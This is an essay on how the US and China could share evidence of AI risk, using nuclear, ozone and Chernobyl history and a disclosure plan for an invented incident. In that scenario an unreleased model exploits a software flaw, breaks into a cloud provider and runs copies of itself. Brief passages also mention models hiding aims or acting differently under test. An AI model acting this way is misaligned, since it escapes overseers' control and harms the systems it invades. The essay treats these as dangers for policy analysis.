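
The prediction was correct. South Africa completed six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh before President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He waited until March 1993 to admit that the programme had existed, as SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm peace research institute, notes. A government that halts one dangerous AI project after seeing a rival's evidence could likewise continue the work in an unmonitored data centre.

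The Soviet Union persuaded the United States, its main adversary, in about a week, mostly by telling it where to look. A tip like this reveals less than a full file of evidence, and the recipient trusts what it finds for itself. An American official could do something similar by telling Beijing which kind of misbehaviour to test for in Chinese models. But this works only if the recipient has the means to look, as the United States did with its satellites.

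### The American warning to India

In late 1995 American satellites spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, India. That December the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed the Indian prime minister's principal secretary a satellite photograph and warned that a test would "backfire". He did not let the Indians keep the photographs, according to Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey*. *The New York Times* then reported the suspected preparations, although the State Department had wanted to avoid publicity.

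India did not test, though the photograph's role in that is uncertain. Documents collected by Burr (2013) at the National Security Archive show that American analysts found their own images "as clear as mud". They also suggest that the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, had let his scientists prepare for a test without deciding to go ahead. He worried about sanctions and had mixed feelings about nuclear weapons. But many observers credited the protest with stopping the test, according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for the US Congress.

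India also learned from the meeting what American analysts looked for. When a new government prepared to test in 1998, workers at Pokhran dug at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage nets and the cables under sand and plants. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, describes how scientists travelled under false names and wore military fatigues at the site. India also drew the satellites' attention to a site more than a thousand miles away by making preparations for a small missile test look like preparations for a much larger one.

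India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, taking Washington by surprise, and Pakistan tested its own less than three weeks later. The American disclosure was one reason for the surprise. Another was that nobody analysed in time the satellite pictures that could have given a warning. Even a warning might not have prevented the tests, because India's new governing party had promised in its election manifesto to exercise the option of nuclear weapons.

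If Wisner's photograph did stop the 1995 test, the United States gained more than two years but made its satellites less useful. Two years would be a very long time in AI. But Rao's restraint ended with his government, and India kept what it had learned about the satellites. Similarly, a Chinese leader who responds well to American evidence can't promise what a successor will do with it.

### Sharing nuclear locks

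Governments have also shared ways of making dangerous technology safer. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have similar protection, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech without explaining how to build them.

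Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied transfers of safety technology between rival countries in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argued that a general description may be enough for a simple technology, because the other country's engineers can work out the rest. More complex technologies depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by working together. Experts can share this know-how without revealing weapon secrets only if they already trust each other.

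RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same history and attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between experts. It says the lack of such contact hindered later cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials were also reluctant to share the locks with Pakistan because they feared that a government with better control over its weapons would keep them closer to launch, which could make war more likely.

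AI safety techniques vary in the same way. A rule that a person must approve any agent's request for new permissions fits in one sentence, but judging whether a model is concealing its aims takes experience with particular models, many of which companies keep secret. American and Chinese researchers would probably need years of contact before they could teach each other such skills safely. Contact at the official level can easily lapse. NTI (2026) reports that rivalry between the two countries has derailed government engagement on nuclear security, although experts met again near Beijing in July.

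### A disclosure plan for an invented incident

*America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026, advises the two countries, as a general rule, to share how they look for dangers and withhold the specifics of what they find. They could discuss how to organise red teams, how to run biology experiments with harmless substitutes, and how to filter a model's output. They would withhold the exact tricks that make a model misbehave, dangerous knowledge of biology or chemistry, and anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

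This rule protects secrets well but would prevent a sceptical government from repeating an experiment. A hypothetical incident shows when a sender might have to disclose more.

Suppose an American company is using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. To get more computing power, the model exploits an unknown flaw in common data-centre software, breaks into a cloud provider and runs copies of itself there for nine days. Some of the copies are on servers in Shenzhen. The company finds out only because an American spy agency was secretly watching network traffic in China and alerted it. Washington wants Beijing to treat the incident as a loss of control and to discuss the pace of AI development.

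| Recipient | What it receives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What happened, how long it lasted, who suffered harm and what the company failed to notice; the software flaw after a fix is available | People can protect themselves, and Beijing can see that Washington is not telling it a different story in private |
| Chinese officials | An immediate warning, the addresses of the affected servers and a temporary way to block the copies | They can stop the copies and find evidence on machines that they control |
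| A joint technical team | The model's instructions and logs, and supervised sessions with the model in a secure room | Chinese specialists can check whether anyone ordered the attack and whether the behaviour recurs |
| Nobody outside the company and the US government | The spy agency's methods, the model's trained parameters, the training recipe and working attack code | The recipients don't need these to check the claim and could use them to spy, attack or build a similar model |

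Chinese officials should hear first, within hours, because the copies are running in China and the officials might otherwise mistake the break-in for an American attack. The software's maker needs the details of the flaw at the same time to begin a fix. Chinese officials could work out from the temporary block where the flaw is, and their hackers might exploit the flaw. Washington would have to accept that risk for a few days, because the copies would keep running without the block.

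The server addresses could also reveal that an American agency had been watching Chinese traffic. The company should search its own logs for the same addresses, so that Washington can truthfully cite those logs as its evidence. If the logs don't contain them, Washington has to choose between protecting its source and warning Beijing promptly. Here the warning seems more important, since Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for an act of war.

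The sender would depart furthest from the advice in *Foreign Affairs* with the joint team. Its members would need to change the model's instructions and watch what it does, as the earlier tests of credibility require, but they could do so without seeing its parameters. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one), so the model's developer would want to limit the number of sessions and keep the transcripts in the room. The Chinese members should choose which logs to read, because otherwise they could suspect the developer of hiding an instruction telling the model to attack.

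Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicly exposing violations can weaken a rule, because it shows how common the violations are and how much they threaten others. If the public hears only that one model after another has escaped, each government may conclude that nobody can control AI and that restraint is pointless. Disclosing what the company has changed since the incident would make that conclusion less likely.

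### Whether to publish safety research without a deal

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States should consider publishing some of its work on alignment and control, even if China publishes nothing in return, because this would make China's models, including its open-weight releases, less likely to escape control. The think tank limits this advice to alignment and control, and thinks American companies have every right to guard their other technology.

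RAND gives several reasons why that line is hard to draw. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A test of hacking skill can also be used to train a model to hack. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips. RAND also applies the lesson of Pakistan's nuclear weapons to AI, warning that better "seatbelts and brakes" could encourage China to drive faster, for instance by putting somewhat safer but still unreliable systems into its armed forces.

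Learning from human feedback is one of the weaker examples. Researchers published the basic method years ago and Chinese companies already use it, so Washington can no longer withhold it. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. That argument has become stronger since early 2025, because AI now does much of the work of building its successors.

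The seatbelt objection applies especially to control research. Control research is meant to let developers safely use models they do not trust, so a good technique gives them a reason to use models they would otherwise have kept out of use. Suppose, as before, that a technique cuts p from 0.2 to 0.15 in the two-government example, so that both governments race. If both would have raced anyway, publishing the technique improves each one's expected result from −32 to −14, a gain of 18. If both would have held back, it lowers the result from 50 to −14, a loss of 64. Publishing is worthwhile if the chance that both would have held back is below 18/82, or about 22%. If the sender also loses 10 units of advantage by publishing, the threshold falls to about 10%.

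Washington and Beijing have no restraint agreement, so the chance that both would hold back is probably below either figure. That supports the Center for American Progress's position for now, at least on techniques that do little to make models more capable. The case for that position would weaken if the two governments came close to an agreement.

RAND prefers to begin with less technical subjects, such as risk management, "red lines" that a model should not cross, and incident reporting. American officials could also learn from China's experience, since all three of its AI regulations required some form of incident reporting as of January 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal in August 2026. It wants the two governments to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, while the United States tightens its chip controls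 and protects its models from theft.

Tests for unsanctioned behaviour might show the Chinese government that its own models are dangerous, which guidelines alone would not do. These tests are also less likely than control techniques to encourage faster development, because a developer that finds a fault has a reason to stop and fix it. A government that wants restraint could therefore publish the tests first, leaving out any hacking exercises that would also serve as training material.

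## Choosing who presents the evidence, and when

Once a government has decided what to disclose, it has to choose who will present it. A minister can reach a rival's leaders but may not understand the evidence, while the scientists who understand it best may never meet anyone with power. Timing matters too, because leaders who ignore a warning one year may act on it the next.

### The possible messengers

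A good messenger can reach decision-makers, can answer hard technical questions, and has no obvious reason to mislead them, but no candidate does well on all three counts.

| Messenger | Access to the rival's leaders | Technical competence | What the rival may suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Indirect, through colleagues who advise the government | High, but companies hold much of the data | They are naive, or their government sent them |
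| Officials | Direct | Often low | They want to hold the rival back |
| AI companies | Limited | Highest, for their own models | They are advertising, or want rules that hurt competitors |
| Third countries | Direct, through ordinary diplomacy | Varies widely | They are speaking for an ally |
| International bodies | Formal and slow | High if they recruit well | Their funders or leading members control them |

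Governments may not respect their own scientists, even though scientists from rival countries often respect each other. *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, notes that during the Cold War, officials in Washington and Moscow tended to dismiss scientifically trained peace campaigners as "amateurs".

Third countries can help present the evidence if they are not too close to the government sharing it. In February 1967 British ministers raised missile defences with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, according to notes at the National Security Archive. Britain was a close American ally, and Kosygin told reporters in London that such defences saved lives and did not cause the arms race. Singapore might be a better choice for AI, since it has good relations with both the United States and China and has already tested AI models with a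 research institute in Beijing.

Messengers can also divide the work. A company could supply the logs of an accident, scientists could explain them, and an official could confirm that the government endorses the account. The official's part is especially important in China. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said at a panel there in October 2026 that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top".

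### Missile defences

The most studied attempt to persuade a rival through its scientists concerned anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing them in the early 1960s. Many American scientists came to believe these defences would make both countries less safe.

Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 300. Each can restore its old striking power by building a few hundred more warheads, probably for less than the defence cost its rival, so both spend more without becoming safer. The defence also makes striking first more tempting in a crisis. It would do little against all 1,000 of the rival's warheads, but it could stop the 300 left after a surprise attack had destroyed the other 700 on the ground.

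American scientists put this case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash Conferences, meetings on nuclear danger that began in 1957, and in smaller gatherings that grew out of them. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, checked Evangelista's account of what followed. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but had warmed to the argument by the end of the year, after several informal meetings. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with later helping to persuade their government.

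The American government put the argument to Kosygin directly at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Over lunch on the first day, the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, urged him to accept limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin thought the Americans wanted to limit only defences, and he blamed the arms race on offensive weapons. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, he also objected to a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, which he took as a "commercial approach" to the problem. McNamara and President Johnson corrected the misunderstanding, but two days later Kosygin still saw little point in arms talks while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him as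 "bemused" by McNamara's talk.

The Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, an American diplomat reported in a letter from Moscow that August, now at the National Security Archive. The large audience had inhibited McNamara, whom Dobrynin had found much more convincing in private, and the lunch broke up before he finished. Dobrynin added that Soviet diplomats struggled to defend an agreement at home because its opponents raised technical points the diplomats could not answer. Soviet scientists could answer them, which is a reason to brief a rival's experts before its ministers.

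In June 1968, three days after the US Senate voted to fund a missile defence system, the Soviet foreign minister announced that Moscow was ready to talk. When American negotiators proposed very low limits in April 1970, the Soviets immediately accepted them in principle. President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defensive sites. They reduced this to one each in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

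Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union changed its mind. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that American experts developed the theory behind the treaty, won over their own government and then spread their ideas to the Soviet Union. Evangelista traced how Soviet scientists could have carried those ideas to their leaders. The main rival explanation is that Moscow feared losing a race against better American technology. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Nixon's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. If Soviet leaders believed this too, they had reason to want a treaty regardless of their physicists' advice.

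The timing of the Soviet announcement in 1968 supports the explanation based on fear, but the later record is less clear. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Nixon's own system, Safeguard, and the vice-president's vote saved it. A Soviet government moved purely by fear might have waited to see whether Congress would end the programme without asking for anything in return. But it might have wanted to lock in low limits while American opinion favoured them.

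Rani found strong evidence that American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds, but very little evidence that the Soviet scientists then argued the case to their leaders. The leaders did have ways of hearing it. At a 1967 conference, a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed openly about missile defences, which caught the leadership's attention, and one regular delegate worked for the KGB. Soviet officials also began to use the American argument, though perhaps only because the Americans would understand it.

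Rani concluded that two accounts were about equally likely. In one, Soviet advisers had already decided that missile defences would not work, so the leaders gave up very little in the treaty and would probably have signed it without the scientists' warnings. In the other, the leaders still had hopes for the technology, and the warnings may have been decisive. There is therefore perhaps an even chance that persuasion was necessary, and it had the best chance of working because Brezhnev already wanted an arms agreement.

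The treaty's American supporters backed it for different reasons. The State Department wanted to limit a dangerous technology permanently. Laird and Packard wanted to hold the Soviet Union back until Congress would pay for a larger American system, and they made sure the treaty allowed research and withdrawal. A government seeking restraint on AI may also need support from officials who care more about their rival's progress than about the danger.

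The scientific contacts outlasted the treaty negotiations. In 1983, after President Ronald Reagan proposed a new missile defence known as "Star Wars", a group of Soviet scientists wrote to ask American colleagues whether they had changed their minds about such defences. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, von Hippel (2013) recalls that the letter credited American physicists with convincing senior Soviet physicists of the case against missile defence in the late 1960s. The group's chairman, Evgeny Velikhov, was already advising Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and soon dismissed such defences as "sheer fantasy". In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok doubts that the scientists had fully reassured him, because Gorbachev went on treating Reagan's plan as a possible threat throughout 1986. Even so, the scientists gave him a cheaper response than building a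 Soviet copy.

### The ozone layer

In the 1980s the United States used scientists and diplomats together to persuade other governments to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European governments resisted broader limits.

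In 1986 and 1987 the State Department sent teams of scientists and diplomats to Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. They could draw on an assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries, which NASA had coordinated with the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies. In April 1987 modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, and compared forecasts based on the same assumptions about CFC emissions. The forecasts agreed closely enough that governments could no longer blame their disagreement about policy on differences between the models.

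Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that European manufacturers suspected American companies of supporting limits because they had secretly developed substitutes and wanted to take over the Europeans' markets. Shared modelling helped to answer the scientific side of this objection, and the Americans answered the commercial side by accepting the same limits. Chinese officials could have a similar suspicion about American AI companies that call for pacing.

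On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. British researchers had reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but scientists still disagreed about its cause, and negotiators deliberately avoided relying on it. Two weeks after the signing, an expedition flying from Chile announced evidence linking the hole to chlorine. Governments then tightened the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs entirely. They had been able to sign before the science was settled because the treaty included regular scientific reviews and they expected to revise the limits.

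The economics made the evidence much easier to act on. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. People would still have refrigerators, and DuPont could sell the substitutes.

The United States also had reason to act whatever other countries did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion over many decades, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States was like a government in the two-government example that puts p above 1/4 and would restrain itself even if its rival kept racing.

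Frontier AI also has few producers, so a small number of governments could limit it. But nobody has a substitute that offers the same military and economic advantages without the danger, and a country that stopped alone could lose far more than $21 billion. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that governments will act on uncertain science, but weak evidence that they will do so at great cost. China joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1991, after richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes.

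### Nuclear winter

Soviet and American scientists also warned their governments about a danger that neither side had fully considered. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and keep land temperatures below freezing for about three months, an effect they called nuclear winter. Soviet scientists soon published similar results, using a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere that included the heat stored in the oceans. In late 1983 the two groups discussed their findings over a televised satellite link.

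KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022) says this agreement between American and Soviet scientists helped persuade both Reagan and Gorbachev that nobody could win a nuclear war. Stenchikov, one of the Soviet modellers, worked at KAUST, a Saudi university, when he won the award, so the university had reason to praise his influence.

The CIA was much less impressed at the time. In *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), its analysts judged that the Soviet studies drew almost entirely on American ideas, data and models. If so, the two sets of results were not independent, and an error in the American assumptions about smoke would have affected both. The CIA also thought Moscow was using the research as propaganda against American weapons, while Soviet scientists admitted in private that they were much less certain. The agency predicted that nuclear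 winter alone would not change Soviet policy, partly because Soviet leaders saw no change in American weapons programmes. But its analysts acknowledged that they did not know what Soviet leaders thought in private.

Later studies weakened the original forecast of nuclear winter. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found that the cooling would probably be much milder, closer to autumn than winter, though still dangerous for farming. Since 2007, newer climate models have again produced severe cooling that lasts for years. If a government bases its case for restraint on a single dramatic forecast, its rival will probably notice when that forecast is revised.

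Gorbachev gave the nuclear winter forecast some credit. In a 1994 interview that Zubok quotes, he said that he knew the report when he took control of the Soviet arsenal, but that he already understood how destructive the weapons were. In a 2000 interview, he called the findings of Russian and American scientists "a great stimulus" to act. These statements are good evidence that he had heard the warning and valued it, but leaders often give nobler reasons for their decisions in hindsight. Zubok stresses other motives. Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet economy and thought the arms race made that impossible, and the Soviet leadership had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war.

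In December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan signed their first major treaty, which eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. By then scientists had lowered their estimates of how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. This suggests that the exact severity of nuclear winter mattered less to Gorbachev than the point that even a successful attack could ruin the attacker. A similar point applies to AI, since a country that loses control of its own model could suffer as much as its rival.

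Carrying such messages can be dangerous for scientists. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet writer on nuclear winter, testified to the US Congress and used American computers. On 31 March 1985 he gave a talk in Córdoba, Spain, travelled to Madrid and disappeared. Nobody has established what happened to him, according to the Pulitzer Center. Chinese and American AI scientists who share findings could come under suspicion from their own security services, so both governments have a reason to approve their contacts in advance.

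### Chernobyl and the case against waiting for an accident

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government told the world two days later, only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Zubok writes that the accident "forced" Gorbachev to act. Soviet officials had to mobilise troops, evacuate whole towns and admit that secrecy had made the disaster worse. Gorbachev began to argue that a country could kill its enemy slowly by exploding all its nuclear weapons on its own soil. That September his negotiators accepted inspections on Soviet territory for the first time in an arms control agreement, although the agreement covered only conventional forces.

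Chernobyl sped up a change that had already begun. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985 and proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986. People who could take advantage of the accident were also in place. In October 1985 Velikhov had suggested to Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, that private scientists might check whether the Soviet Union was observing its test ban. They held a workshop in Moscow the month after the accident, and by July an American environmental group had set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Members of the Politburo objected, and when Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov told him that the Americans had already arrived.

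An accident can therefore make a leader more willing to listen, but it helps most when scientists already know each other and have a proposal ready. It would be a mistake, for several reasons, for supporters of restraint to save their best evidence until a serious AI accident gives them an audience.

The first accident large enough to frighten both governments could be impossible to reverse. The Chernobyl disaster stopped spreading once workers had contained the reactor, but an AI system that had copied itself onto computers in many countries might keep spreading.

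Governments can also draw different lessons from the same accident. Many Western officials blamed Chernobyl on Soviet reactor design and poor management, and concluded that their own reactors were safe. Chinese officials could respond to an American AI accident in the same way. Chernobyl persuaded the leader of the country it hurt, but the next serious AI accident may hurt only one of the countries that would have to agree, and the others may not be persuaded.

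Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* doubts that AI will provide a clear moment of alarm. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose first test, Trinity, clearly showed governments that something had changed. AI improves through frequent commercial releases, so the danger may grow without any single event that leaders in both countries recognise as a turning point.

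The main argument for waiting is that a failed warning may make a later one less persuasive, because the recipient remembers that nothing happened. Suppose a warning has a 20% chance of persuading a rival now and a 60% chance after an accident. Warning now and again after an accident is better than waiting if the early failure leaves the later chance above 50%. If the later chance falls to 55%, for example, the combined chance is 64%. An early warning is even more valuable if the first accident might be severe enough to leave no opportunity for another warning. Senders can protect their credibility by not claiming that disaster is imminent.

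The speed of AI development strengthens the case for starting early. A treaty on missile defences came about eight years after the first Soviets accepted the argument against them, and Gorbachev and Reagan signed their nuclear arms treaty about 20 months after Chernobyl. Companies now release stronger AI models every few weeks.

### Today's channels between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest equivalent to the early Pugwash meetings. The Dialogues began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The participants warned that AI might pose an existential risk within decades. They asked governments to register the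 most capable models and to define "red lines" that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Further meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024.

These dialogues can give leaders a short list of dangers and remedies that respected scientists from both countries have endorsed. An American official can cite Yao's signature to show Beijing that the concern is not an American invention, and a Chinese official can cite Russell's in Washington. But the scientists cannot see most of the companies' internal data, and nobody has to follow their recommendations.

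Some of the same Chinese scientists helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which opened in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it is a network of existing universities and research centres, though its supporters present it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff or budget of its own and did not test models, although several of its members did. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

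CnAISDA is valuable as a messenger because of the people connected with it. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work. Singer and colleagues think the group may have influenced how Chinese leaders think about AI risk, but they suspect that Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly to secure a place in international discussions. If an American scientist persuaded Xue or Yao, either could take the argument to senior officials who already trusted them, as may have happened in the missile defence case. CnAISDA itself has no known power to slow a Chinese company.

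Chinese scientists have also addressed an American political audience. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill with the American-based researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Xue and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video. In *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, Sanders said that the people building AI admit they may not be able to control it. The event let American politicians and voters hear similar fears directly from Chinese experts, which weakens the claim that nobody in China cares about the danger.

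The Capitol Hill discussion probably had little influence on the White House. Sanders is one of President Trump's best-known opponents, so his support may make some Republicans more suspicious of the message. Trump spoke of working with Xi on AI "guardrails" two weeks later (Wong, 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*), but nothing suggests that the discussion was the cause. To reach the administration, Chinese scientists would need a host it trusts, such as a Republican senator on a national security committee.

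Wong proposes a more regular arrangement, in which scientists and officials attending in a private capacity would jointly maintain tests for dangerous behaviour such as seeking power or resisting human control. Unlike a public event, this could provide a shared set of results that each government's own advisers had helped to produce. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, made a compatible suggestion at the Brookings panel. He wanted technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, without requiring either country to accept limits first.

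### Getting the evidence to people with power

The SI Dialogue gives officials a formal place to present evidence, but neither government has a single institution that can test a frontier model, judge what the result means for national security and act on it. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It blames the gap for the end of the 2024 Geneva talks, which both countries had left mostly to diplomats and generalists. When the American administration changed, no specialist agency had enough of a stake in the talks to keep them going.

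On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing leading companies' models. It relies on voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. Treasury Secretary Bessent has access to Trump, but his department has little expertise in AI. Energy Department experts have been testing Anthropic's models in secret for nuclear dangers since April 2024, so they could contribute if the talks turn to weapons of mass destruction.

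China divides responsibilities differently. Its foreign ministry can attend talks but relies on outside experts, including Xue's institute, and cannot give orders to the agencies that oversee AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers generative AI services, has better access to the country's top leaders. Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, helps run the party commission above it, so the Asia Society expects the agency's warnings about AI to reach those leaders quickly.

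The mismatch makes it hard for either government to find a suitable counterpart. CAISI is a government agency with its own testers, while CnAISDA is a network without any. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's most capable members, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner. Each side may also misread the other's actions. Washington may suspect Chinese researchers of trying to steal technology when they ask to test American models, and Beijing may see American companies as part of the military because they work closely with the US government on testing.

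American evidence would be more likely to persuade Beijing if it arrived by two routes at once. Bessent could present the main findings to Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side of the trade talks, so that Chinese experts had permission to take them seriously. CAISI could give the test instructions to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member of CnAISDA. The laboratory would run the tests on a Chinese model and report to the Cyberspace Administration, so Xi would hear about a Chinese system from his own officials.

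Chinese evidence would have to reach Trump in a similar way. The Shanghai laboratory could send its tests to CAISI, but CAISI would need a more influential sponsor, such as Bessent or the National Security Agency, to bring him the results. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists. Those officials could start talking to them before either side has alarming evidence, since it took several meetings in 1964 to change even one Soviet scientist's mind.

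## Judging how foreign governments respond

A government that receives a warning about AI can agree that the danger is serious and then change nothing. The sender can judge a rival's response by six signs, listed here from weakest to strongest: what its leaders say, what its officials publish, the rules it imposes on its own companies, the money and staff it commits, the releases it delays and the outside checks it accepts. Outside checks are the strongest sign because a government that meant to keep racing would hardly ever admit inspectors, though it would readily make a speech.

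### Signs of real movement

A speech is weak evidence that a government is committed to restraint, because it takes little effort. An official document is stronger evidence, because several agencies have to agree on the text and junior officials then work from it. So are rules, which anger the companies that must obey them, and money and staff, which have to come from some other programme. Delaying a release or accepting outside checks is also stronger evidence than a speech, because a delay loses the company revenue and the country prestige, and checks could expose both secrets and cheating.

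Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival would hold back under a restraint agreement. The table shows invented figures for how often each sign would appear, and how confident the government should be after seeing it, calculated using Bayes' rule.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if the rival would hold back | Chance if the rival would race | Confidence if the sign appears | Confidence if it doesn't |
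|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' words | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Official documents | 85% | 50% | 30% | 7% |
| Domestic rules | 70% | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| Money and staff | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Delayed releases | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Outside checks | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

In the two-government example, at p = 0.2, a government needs to be about 44% sure of its rival's restraint before it will hold back. With these figures, only a delayed release or outside checks would be enough alone to reach that level. A leader calling AI dangerous barely raises confidence, but the last column shows that a leader's refusal to say so gives good reason for doubt. Refusing inspectors is weaker evidence against a government, since one that sincerely wanted restraint might still refuse them to protect its secrets.

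Signs that a warning has influenced a government overlap, so the sender can't count a speech and a matching policy paper as two separate pieces of evidence. The signs also have other possible explanations. A company may delay a model because it isn't ready, and a government may write AI rules mainly to control what citizens read. If a change began before the warning arrived, the warning didn't cause it.

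### Chinese reactions to the American evidence

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Chinese specialists mostly believed what the company said about it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes the mood as grudging esteem, despite Claude's reputation in China as "anti-China AI". One security researcher joked that half the profession should jump into a river if the claims were true. A writer for GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended Anthropic's decision not to release the model to the public. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were more worried about Chinese companies being left out. Anthropic was letting selected companies, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software, even though Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the same software.

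By August, Chinese officials reportedly feared that models like Mythos could be used in attacks, and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. They were also drafting countermeasures, including possible sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. These claims come from a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed. If the report is right, the officials believed the evidence of the model's power and concluded that China needed such a model too, which is the main risk of showing this kind of evidence to a rival.

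The Hugging Face attack drew more attention to the problem of control. On 29 August *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, covered it in sober, technical language. Its reporters stressed that nobody had ordered the attack, and asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state-directed newspaper gave so much space to a story with little connection to China, but noted that the article proposed no policy.

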